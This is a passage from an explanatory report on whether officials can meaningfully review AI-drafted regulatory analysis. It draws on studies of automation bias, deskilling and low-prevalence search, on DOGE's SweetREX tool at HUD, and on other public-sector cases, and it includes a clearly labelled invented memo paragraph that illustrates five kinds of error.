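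The research was about cockpits, and reading a memo is different from watching instruments, but it suggests how a shortage of time and reliable drafts could together weaken review. An official who has set aside an afternoon for one draft may stay alert even though the last 50 were fine. If she is also answering comments on another rule and covering for a colleague who has left, she is more like the people in the research who lapsed. Staff cuts would therefore leave reviewers less time and also make them more likely to miss a reliable model's errors.

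People searching a cluttered display for a target, as a baggage screener looks for a knife, also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they have nothing else to do. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that other researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

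The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner, reporting that it is absent after inspecting less of the display (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*). Extra time doesn't seem to solve this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, one of which forced people to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

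It is hard to say how large the effect would be for memos, partly because it depends on whether errors are counted per memo or per claim. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 percent. If one AI-drafted memo in five contained a serious error, the rate per memo would be much higher than that. Errors would still be rare per claim, because a 40-page rule contains hundreds of claims and perhaps one or two serious mistakes. A reviewer who checks claims one at a time therefore faces a rate closer to the baggage screener's.

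*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Reviewing a memo is probably harder than screening, because a screener knows what a knife looks like, while an error in a memo can take almost any form. But nobody has shown that the percentages carry over to memos.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

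Visual search experiments vary how often there is something to find. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led the consultant study, instead varied how good the AI was. He asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

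He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or a perfect one. The recruiters knew which kind they had. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right, and then 32 more without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

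Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters using an AI that was 85 percent accurate spent less time and effort on each application than those using one that was 75 percent accurate. They were also more likely to follow the AI's recommendation automatically, and their assessments were less accurate. These results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

He explains this with a small model. A reviewer earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can check the case herself, which always gives the right answer but reduces her payoff by C, or she can follow the AI with no reduction and be right with probability p. She earns 1 − C if she checks and p on average if she follows the AI, so she checks only when p is lower than 1 − C.

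Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI is 88 percent likely to be right, she checks its answer, and all her decisions are right. If a better AI is 92 percent likely to be right, she stops checking, and 8 decisions in 100 are wrong. Her choice is sensible because her average payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.92, but her employer gets more errors. Errors fall again as the AI approaches perfect accuracy, so they are most frequent when the AI is just accurate enough for her to stop checking.

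Dell'Acqua says it is unrealistic to assume that checking always gives the right answer, but he argues that the tension remains without that assumption. The model is useful for memos because C varies from check to check. It is low for opening a cited study and high for looking for evidence that the draft left out. If a check has a C of 0.3, the reviewer stops doing it once the draft is more than 70 percent likely to be right, but she continues with checks that have a low C. Too much work has the same effect, because C rises for every check when other drafts are waiting. This fits the patent examiners, who cut back on obviousness rejections first.

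The experimental result is less secure than the model. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, that the recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the worse AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. The one-point difference between the two AI groups is negligible. The gap that barely reached statistical significance was in a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were.

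Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI as "performing very well" and the other only as "performing well", so the praise may have mattered as much as the AI's accuracy. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

The recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, but his figures show that they also interfered too much. They would have scored about 85 percent by following the AI every time, and they lost more than 10 points by overruling it when it was right. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question with a known answer, but a memo recommending a rule contains many questions, some with no agreed answer.

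### When a better model leaves more errors behind

As government departments adopt better models, the drafts should contain fewer errors, and reviewers will probably check them less closely. The number of errors left after review is the number in the drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. A better model therefore leaves fewer errors only if the number in the drafts falls by a larger factor than the share missed rises. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

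| | Memos | Serious errors in drafts | Catch rate | Errors left | Errors left per 100 memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 20 | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Better model, reviewers relax | 100 | 10 | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| Better model, reviewers barely look | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Better model, twice as many memos | 200 | 20 | 40% | 12 | 6 |

The better model makes half as many errors, so fewer get through unless the share that reviewers miss more than doubles. Reviewers missed 40 percent with the old model, so they would have to miss more than 80 percent with the new one for more errors to get through. In the second row, fewer errors get through even though the reviewers have become noticeably less careful.

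An agency has more to lose from complacency if its reviewers were good to begin with. If they used to catch 90 percent of errors, 2 of the 20 got through with the old model. With the better model, the same number get through if the catch rate falls to 80 percent, and more get through if it falls further. But if reviewers used to catch only 40 percent, 12 errors got through, and the better model leaves at most 10 even if nobody reads the drafts.

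The visual search results suggest that when errors become rarer, people usually miss fewer of them in total, as long as the amount of work stays the same. If half of 1,000 displays contain a target, missing 7 percent of the targets means 35 misses. If only 1 percent contain one, missing 30 percent means 3. A model is unlikely to cut its errors fiftyfold in one step, but the miss rate in that experiment rose only about fourfold.

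Higher volume is the more likely way to lose the gain from a better model. In the last row of the table, the agency uses the better model to produce twice as many memos with the same staff. Each memo is less likely to contain a serious error than before, but the agency issues 12 serious errors instead of 8. That might be acceptable if the additional memos are worth having, but for rules that bind the public, the total number of errors matters more than the average per memo. The agency could hire reviewers in proportion to the drafts, but the purpose of using AI is usually to manage with fewer people.

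The simple multiplication ignores the errors that reviewers can add, as the recruiters did when they overruled a correct AI. It also ignores the possibility that a better model may get rid of the errors that were easiest to catch. Suppose the old model's 20 errors were 10 invented citations, of which reviewers caught 9, and 10 faulty inferences, of which they caught 3. That gives the 60 percent in the first row. If the better model invents no citations but makes as many faulty inferences as before, equally careful reviewers catch 3 of its 10 errors. The number of errors in the drafts has halved, but the number that gets past review has fallen only from 8 to 7.

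In that case reviewers' corrections would drop from 12 to 3, just as they might if the reviewers had stopped reading closely. The office could tell which had happened by planting errors in the drafts, provided that it planted faulty inferences as well as fake citations.

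## How much expertise does a reviewer need?

A careful reviewer with enough time can discover an invented citation by searching for the study, but she can miss a faulty inference about truck brakes, however hard she looks, if she knows nothing about brakes. Some of the clearest measurements of how much experience helps come from radiology, where researchers can show novices and veterans the same wrong suggestion and count how many follow it.

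### Novices and veterans with the same wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists in three experience groups rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

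| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. An office whose drafts are usually sound would therefore have trouble telling its expert reviewers from its novices by their results. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The moderately experienced group did little better than the inexperienced one, so experience may protect reviewers from wrong suggestions only after a long time in the job.

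AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, adds that inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings. They were the most likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

These percentages compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how each group would have done without suggestions. In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal 63.3 percent of the time on their own and 23.3 percent of the time with the AI. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers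 and was 63.3 percent both times for very experienced readers.

Without AI, the novices did as well on these scans as the veterans. The veterans' advantage was that they kept to their own reading when the AI contradicted it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, though, so the veterans' results may have stayed the same partly by luck.

The two studies differ on whether long experience removes the bias or only reduces it. One possible reason is that the aneurysm AI marked a particular spot, which an experienced reader could check and recognise as a harmless quirk of the artery. A suggested mammogram rating sums up the whole image, so the reader has nothing as specific to check. If that is right, an expert reviewer should be better at catching an error in a specific claim, such as "brake linings wear out in six months", than in an overall conclusion, such as "the benefits of this rule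 justify its costs".

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* found that consultants with a year or less at the firm did 12 points worse on the problem than those with longer service. That figure is an average over people with and without GPT-4, so it doesn't show that longer service helped anyone resist GPT-4's wrong answer. The comparison also included no veterans.

Experience can also make people relax, as Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did when they had the better AI.

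### A little knowledge of AI

An agency that can't hire brake engineers might try teaching its remaining staff about AI instead. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

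Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from how much they had heard about it, whether they had coded or used AI applications, and two quiz questions. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers attribute the rise to people with a modest background knowing enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits.

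The bend is small, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on the quiz questions. Switching less often also isn't always better, since the advice was sometimes right. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are more useful. About half of the switches made by those with little background in AI corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people who were poor at identifying aircraft choose which advice to take.

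Skill at the task also reduced reliance on AI. People who got every practice aircraft right switched answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. But when the advice came from a human analyst whom the survey described as extensively trained, people switched about 24 percent of the time regardless of skill. A skilled reviewer might be similarly trusting of an AI draft that arrives under a respected colleague's name.

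Members of the public identifying aircraft in ten seconds are in a very different position from officials reading a memo. Still, the curve is a reason to be wary of short AI courses, which could move staff from knowing nothing to knowing a little. Another reason is that 20 hours of training failed to protect the Pakistani physicians.

### Five errors in one paragraph

"Expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a reviewer may have one without the others. The following paragraph from a memo on truck brakes is invented, including its Act, study and figures.

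> Crashes caused by brake failure rose from 268 in 2014 to 412 in 2024. Many happen on long descents, where worn linings are the usual cause. Harlan and Reyes (2021) found that monthly inspection prevented 37 percent of brake failures. The Department has not previously proposed a monthly interval. Section 12 of the Truck Safety Act allows the Secretary to set inspection intervals for commercial trucks, so the Department proposes to require monthly inspection of all of them.

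It contains five errors, and each takes a different kind of knowledge to notice.

| Claim | What is wrong | Knowledge that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes rose from 268 to 412 | In 2015 the Department began to include crashes in which brakes were only a contributing factor | The data |
| Worn linings are the usual cause on long descents | Brakes there mostly fail because they overheat, which depends on speed, gear and load | The subject |
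| Harlan and Reyes found a 37 percent reduction | The study doesn't exist | The model's typical failures |
| The Department has never proposed a monthly interval | It did so in 2011 and withdrew the proposal because the costs exceeded the benefits | The agency's past decisions |
| The Secretary can set intervals for all commercial trucks | Section 12 says so, but section 31 exempts farm trucks | The statute |

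A junior employee who opened every source would catch only the invented study. She would find both crash figures in the Department's tables and the power to set intervals in section 12, so she would reasonably mark those claims as correct.

Given enough time, she could find the other errors by reading the whole Act, studying the notes to the crash tables, searching the archive for old proposals and telephoning an engineer. That might take her several days, while a statistician who has used the crash tables would remember the 2015 change immediately. In the terms of Dell'Acqua's model, expertise reduces the effort of checking, which in a hurried office often determines whether anyone checks at all.

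The errors also differ in how much harm they do. The Department could delete the study, exempt the farm trucks and mention the 2011 proposal, and still keep the rule. The mistake about linings undermines the rule, because a monthly inspection at the depot does little to stop a driver overheating the brakes on a mountain. A reviewer who caught the other four errors but missed this one would have found 80 percent of them and still approved a rule that mostly didn't work.

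Knowledge of how models fail is the easiest of the five to teach, but here it reveals only one error. A reviewer who has it knows where to be suspicious but not what the right answer is.

Few people have all five kinds of knowledge, which is one reason a rule normally passes through so many offices. The chief counsel's staff know the statute. The people who know brakes and crash data are more likely to work in the part of the department that wants the rule, which normally drafts it. If the agency cuts those jobs because a model can write the draft, it loses the people best placed to notice the errors about overheating and the 2015 change, even if it keeps every lawyer.

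### Keeping the skill without the practice

An agency could keep its engineers and statisticians and have them review drafts instead of writing them. That works only if they can still judge the work well after they stop doing it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and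 had about 28 years' experience on average.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four clinics. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it.

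The study has no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, as patent examiners did when they had fewer hours. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates fell the most at two clinics where they had been unusually high, which could be partly a return to normal.

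Another doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the 28.4 percent they found before the AI was introduced. The gap could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for other specialists, thinks differences between the patients likely still affect the result despite the adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

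A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, and the differences could all be due to chance.

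Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would mean the Polish doctors had lost concentration more than ability. But the Norwegian veterans got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

Both studies probably understate the risk to a memo reviewer. The doctors still did the whole examination themselves, with or without AI, and the Polish study covered only a few months. An analyst who reviews AI drafts stops searching the data and building the argument, possibly for years. Her agency could have her write some memos without AI to stay in practice, but that would use up some of the time AI saves.

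### Juniors who never write a draft

Universities teach the physics of brakes and law schools teach how to read a statute, but nobody outside the Department teaches that the crash count changed in 2015 or that a monthly interval failed in 2011. Analysts learn such things by using the data and reading old files while they write, so a junior analyst who only edits AI drafts has much less reason to come across them.

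The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether beginners learn from working with AI. In the Norwegian study, the seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9 percent of examinations before using the AI and 39.5 percent while using it. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3 percent, but the remaining gain nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The AI helped the beginners while they used it, but it is not clear that they learned anything from it. With so few examinations from three of the seven, the study could have missed a modest lasting gain.

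Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They looked back at the records of six doctors, a very small sample, and found that training with AI improved the quality of the trainees' later colonoscopies. The trainees in both studies handled the camera themselves while the AI pointed things out, so they resemble a junior who writes a memo and gets comments from a model more than one who receives a finished draft from it.

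A government office would be slow to notice that new staff were no longer learning to review. Its current senior reviewers learned by drafting, and they may keep catching errors for another decade. A one- or two-year trial of AI drafting would measure their skill but could not detect that nobody else was acquiring it.

### Can the model supply the missing knowledge?

Supporters of AI drafting can reply that the reviewer doesn't need to be an expert because the model can inform her. There is good evidence that, on tasks AI does well, it helps less skilled people most, as it did the weaker consultants on the shoe tasks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes similar results from customer support, where the gains went mainly to lower-skilled workers, and from law school exams, where the weakest students improved greatly and the strongest did worse with AI.

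The same paper cites a contrary case among small business owners in Kenya. Owners who were already doing well profited from an AI's advice, but struggling owners tended to do worse when they followed it. This is probably because general business advice contains both good and bad ideas, and successful owners are better at telling them apart. A memo reviewer's work matters when the draft is wrong, and she then has the same problem of telling good ideas from bad.

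How much a model can help her therefore depends on whether she can check its answer. Suppose she asks whether anything else in the Truck Safety Act limits section 12, and the model cites section 31. She can read that exemption in five minutes without being a lawyer. She can also check the 2011 proposal if the Department published it, and the change in the crash count if someone recorded it where the model can find it.

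The claim about worn linings is harder to check. The model's answer might be that overheating matters more, or it might be a fluent paragraph about wear that supports the draft. She couldn't tell which answer was right without knowing about brakes or asking someone who does. An office that has lost staff can use a model fairly safely to find documents its former staff knew about, but if it uses one to replace the engineer's judgement, nobody left in the office will know when the model is wrong.

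## When does review by officials become rubber-stamping?

A reviewer who knows that the model is wrong still has to say so, and her employer can make that easy or hard. Public agencies have asked officials to check computers' recommendations for more than a decade, and how well the officials have done it depends heavily on what happens to them when they disagree.

### The housing department's spreadsheet

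In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until that May, brought the deregulation tool SweetREX to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool compared each section of HUD's regulations with the statute behind it and recommended keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that has sued HUD and other agencies for AI records, obtained DOGE's slides and instructions through freedom of information requests. FedScoop, a government technology trade publication, described them in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

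In a slide from the released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, DOGE told HUD staff, "All you do is review the spreadsheet with recommendations, then edit or comment". It also promised them "full control" over which regulations stayed. Lawyers were to rewrite the resulting documents before they went to the White House. In principle, then, staff could disagree with the tool, and someone else would read the result.

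The detailed instructions favored deletion. DOGE told staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and asked for different amounts of work depending on their answer.

| Tool's recommendation | Reviewer's view | What she had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the section | Agrees | Select "agree" and move on |
| Delete the section | Disagrees | Write three or four sentences on why it is essential, then look for parts to delete |
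| Keep the section | Agrees | Select "agree", then look for parts to delete |
| Keep the section | Disagrees | Write about one sentence and move on |

Apart from a few administrative columns, a reviewer could finish a row quickly only by deleting the section. She might read the statute, conclude that the tool was wrong, and still let the deletion stand because she had 40 more rows to do. That would be rubber-stamping without automation bias, because she disagreed with the tool's recommendation.

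DOGE had a practical reason to ask for explanations, because the software used them to draft the rule. But US law requires the agency to justify removing a regulation, so longer explanations would have been more useful for the deletions.

DOGE claimed in another presentation that HUD had used its AI tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", according to *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*. The work took less than two weeks, according to Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which cites the Washington Post. That sounds too fast for a real review, but whether it was depends on how many people took part, which nobody has published.

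*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, gives one way to estimate when review becomes rubber-stamping. It reports that DOGE proposed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. At that pace, reviewing 1,083 sections would take 217 hours, or about three people working full time for ten days. At an hour each, it would take about 14 people the same ten days. Twelve minutes is enough to read a short section and the tool's reasons for deleting it, but rarely enough to check those reasons against the statute. The figure of 1,083 comes from people who were advertising the tool's speed.

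One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including claiming that the writers of some regulations had misunderstood the law when the tool itself had misread it. This account comes from a single unnamed person, and it shows that at least one reviewer was checking the tool's work. It is unknown whether the employee's corrections changed anything. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, shows whether HUD rescinded anything on the tool's advice. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

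### Polish clerks and the computer's category

Poland has a longer record, although its officials reviewed decisions about people, not rules. From 2014 its job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked fixed questions and entered the answers, and a computer scored them and assigned a profile. People in the third profile, whom the computer rated furthest from finding work, could get much less help than those in the second.

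Polish clerks could change the profile a computer system gave an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz 2015), a study for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last of these is automation bias, because a clerk who was short of time or afraid of her supervisor might have known that the profile was wrong.

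The rate may exaggerate how passive the clerks were. They typed in the answers themselves, so a clerk who thought someone needed training could record an ambiguous answer in a way that led to a better profile, and no override would appear in the data. The rate also can't show how many profiles were wrong, partly because there was no agreed test for the right profile.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out in a regulation what should have been in a statute. Poland abolished profiling the next year. The clerks' power to correct the computer's results played little part in ending it.

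### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical tool calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the tool's input data, so it showed the wrong score for some families.

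The fault created a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the case.

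Screeners most likely departed from the faulty scores because they had information of their own. A screener hears the caller's account, which the score doesn't include, and can look up the family's history. If a neighbour describes a serious injury and the screen shows a low score, the screener has a reason to doubt the score. The study covers one county and doesn't measure whether children were safer as a result, but it is good evidence that human review can work in an agency with ordinary workloads and real consequences.

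A HUD reviewer had less independent information at hand than the screeners did. The spreadsheet gave her the tool's summary of the section, the statutory passages it had selected as relevant, and its rationale. If she had administered the regulation for years, her experience could provide independent information, as the neighbour's phone call did for the screeners. If she hadn't, she could check the tool only against material it had supplied.

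### What the Dutch experiments found

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert, even when other information contradicts it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not.

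The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants did this, and did so as much with human advice as with an algorithm's. If the same holds in an agency, reviewers of an AI draft are more likely to let through an error that agrees with what they already think.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, but unlike the earlier participants they did not follow advice selectively. The experiment therefore does not show that officials accept the advice that suits their prejudices, though people sometimes cite this work as evidence that they do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the officials more careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with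 the help of a discriminatory algorithm. A similar sample might behave differently once the scandal has faded.

The experiments compare an algorithm with a human adviser, so they don't show that officials are good at rejecting bad advice. They suggest that people treat a computer's advice much as they treat a colleague's. Officials who already sign their colleagues' memos without reading them closely may therefore do the same with AI-drafted analysis.

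### Targets, paperwork and blame

The way an agency organises work can cause rubber-stamping, whatever its staff believe about AI. Training the Polish clerks to be sceptical, for example, would not have solved their problem with their supervisors.

Reviewers face the strongest pressure to rubber-stamp when they are given a target for the result. Patent examiners granted more applications when they had fewer hours, but they had no quota of grants to meet. DOGE wanted a list of about 100,000 federal regulations, half the total, for deletion by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. If HUD's reviewers had kept most of their sections, another department would have had to delete more than half of its own to meet the target. A White House spokesman said at the time that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit", so reviewers may not have felt the full pressure of the target.

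Disagreeing can also take more effort or carry more risk than agreeing. At HUD, it meant writing a few sentences and perhaps attending a meeting, because DOGE planned to go through staff's suggested changes with them. In Poland, disagreeing risked annoying a supervisor. The Allegheny screeners sometimes needed permission to overrule the score and did so anyway, so a modest obstacle doesn't always stop people. Such an obstacle probably matters more when the reviewer is only slightly doubtful, which is common with a fluent draft, or when she faces it hundreds of times.

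Officials can also be responsible for a decision without having much authority over it. DOGE said repeatedly in its slides that agency policy and legal teams "make all the decisions". But DOGE had written the nine criteria the tool used to judge regulations, along with more than 8,000 words of prompts. One criterion was whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits. Reviewers could type only in the yellow cells of the spreadsheet, and the instructions called a substantive rewrite of a section a "last resort". Reviewers could keep individual sections, but the spreadsheet gave them no way to object to the criteria.

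If a deletion later turned out to be unlawful, the record would show the email address of the employee who agreed to it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The risk of blame gives the employee a reason to be careful, but also to follow the recommendation, since agreeing with an approved tool is easier to defend than overruling it and being wrong.

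### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He concludes from the evidence that most people cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to algorithms and overrule them at the wrong times. Requiring oversight that doesn't work, he argues, gives the public a false sense of security and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise have defended. When the tool does harm, the agency can blame the overseer.

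SweetREX illustrates the worry. A proposal to let a language model decide which housing rules to abolish would have drawn obvious objections. Saying that staff have "full control" answers those objections, whether or not the staff have time to exercise it.

Green would still allow human review, but he would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead.

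The Allegheny study is the best evidence against his empirical claim, because the screeners did overrule the faulty scores. It undermines the pessimistic reading of his argument, in which human reviewers never make a difference. It doesn't refute the argument itself, because his rule would allow a system with that kind of evidence behind it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility, treat the people affected with dignity or slow things down. They think lawmakers should decide which of these they want and then design the whole system around it. The distinction is useful for a memo, because a minister or agency head has to answer for the decision even if she doesn't make it more accurate. But if her role is to take responsibility, the agency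 shouldn't count her as a check on the draft.

A third, practical difficulty is that Green's test requires evidence that review works, and evidence from one tool may not carry over to the next model or office. An agency that took the test seriously would have to repeat it. That takes staff time, and the agencies with the strongest motive to use AI have the least. Even so, a small test on old documents would be cheaper than defending a faulty rule in court.

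### What an outsider can measure

A journalist, auditor or court can't watch officials think, but they can look for three things in the records.

Time per item is the easiest sign of rubber-stamping to check. At 240 words a minute, a 40-page rule of 16,000 words takes more than an hour to read, so if an office clears it in 20 minutes, nobody has read it all. A longer time is much weaker evidence that someone has read it all, because the document may have sat in an inbox. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the wish to save time is understandable. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said that AI could help draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Whether five hours includes a real check depends on how long the report is and how much of the time goes to preparing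 the files.

The override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject, is simple to calculate but easy to misread. In each of the hypothetical offices below, reviewers change 4 of 100 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 40 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
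| Office C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

An override rate alone can't show whether officials are rubber-stamping. An office with excellent reviewers and a good tool could report the same 4 percent as an office that rubber-stamps, or one that would have done better without any review. The Polish rate of under 1 percent is suspiciously low, but only because we know the tool was a crude questionnaire. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers can overrule a good AI too often, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

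The override rate becomes informative when an auditor can compare it with the tool's errors. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could do this because a fault in the county's tool gave them both a wrong score and a corrected one. An office without such a fault can plant errors. If that isn't possible, an auditor can check how overrides are distributed. If reviewers change as many simple recommendations as difficult ones, or if one programme office disagrees with 15 percent of recommendations and another with similar regulations disagrees with none, something other than the tool's quality is probably driving the overrides.

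The best evidence of whether officials meaningfully reviewed an AI draft is a record of the changes between that draft and what the agency issued. It lets an outsider see whether reviewers changed only the wording or also the numbers, the alternatives and the conclusion, and whether they gave reasons. A single document proves little, because a draft that needed no changes would leave the same record as one nobody read. But fifty documents with only punctuation changes would be hard to explain if officials had reviewed the substance.

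SweetREX would have produced an unusually good record of review. Each row of its spreadsheets has the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's answer, any explanation and an email address. With the completed spreadsheets, an outsider could work out how often each office disagreed with the AI, and the files' version history might show how long each answer took. Traditional clearance, in which an official signs a cover sheet, leaves no comparable record. The Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion of prompts and outputs could leave no AI text to compare with the officials' decisions.

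### What the law requires

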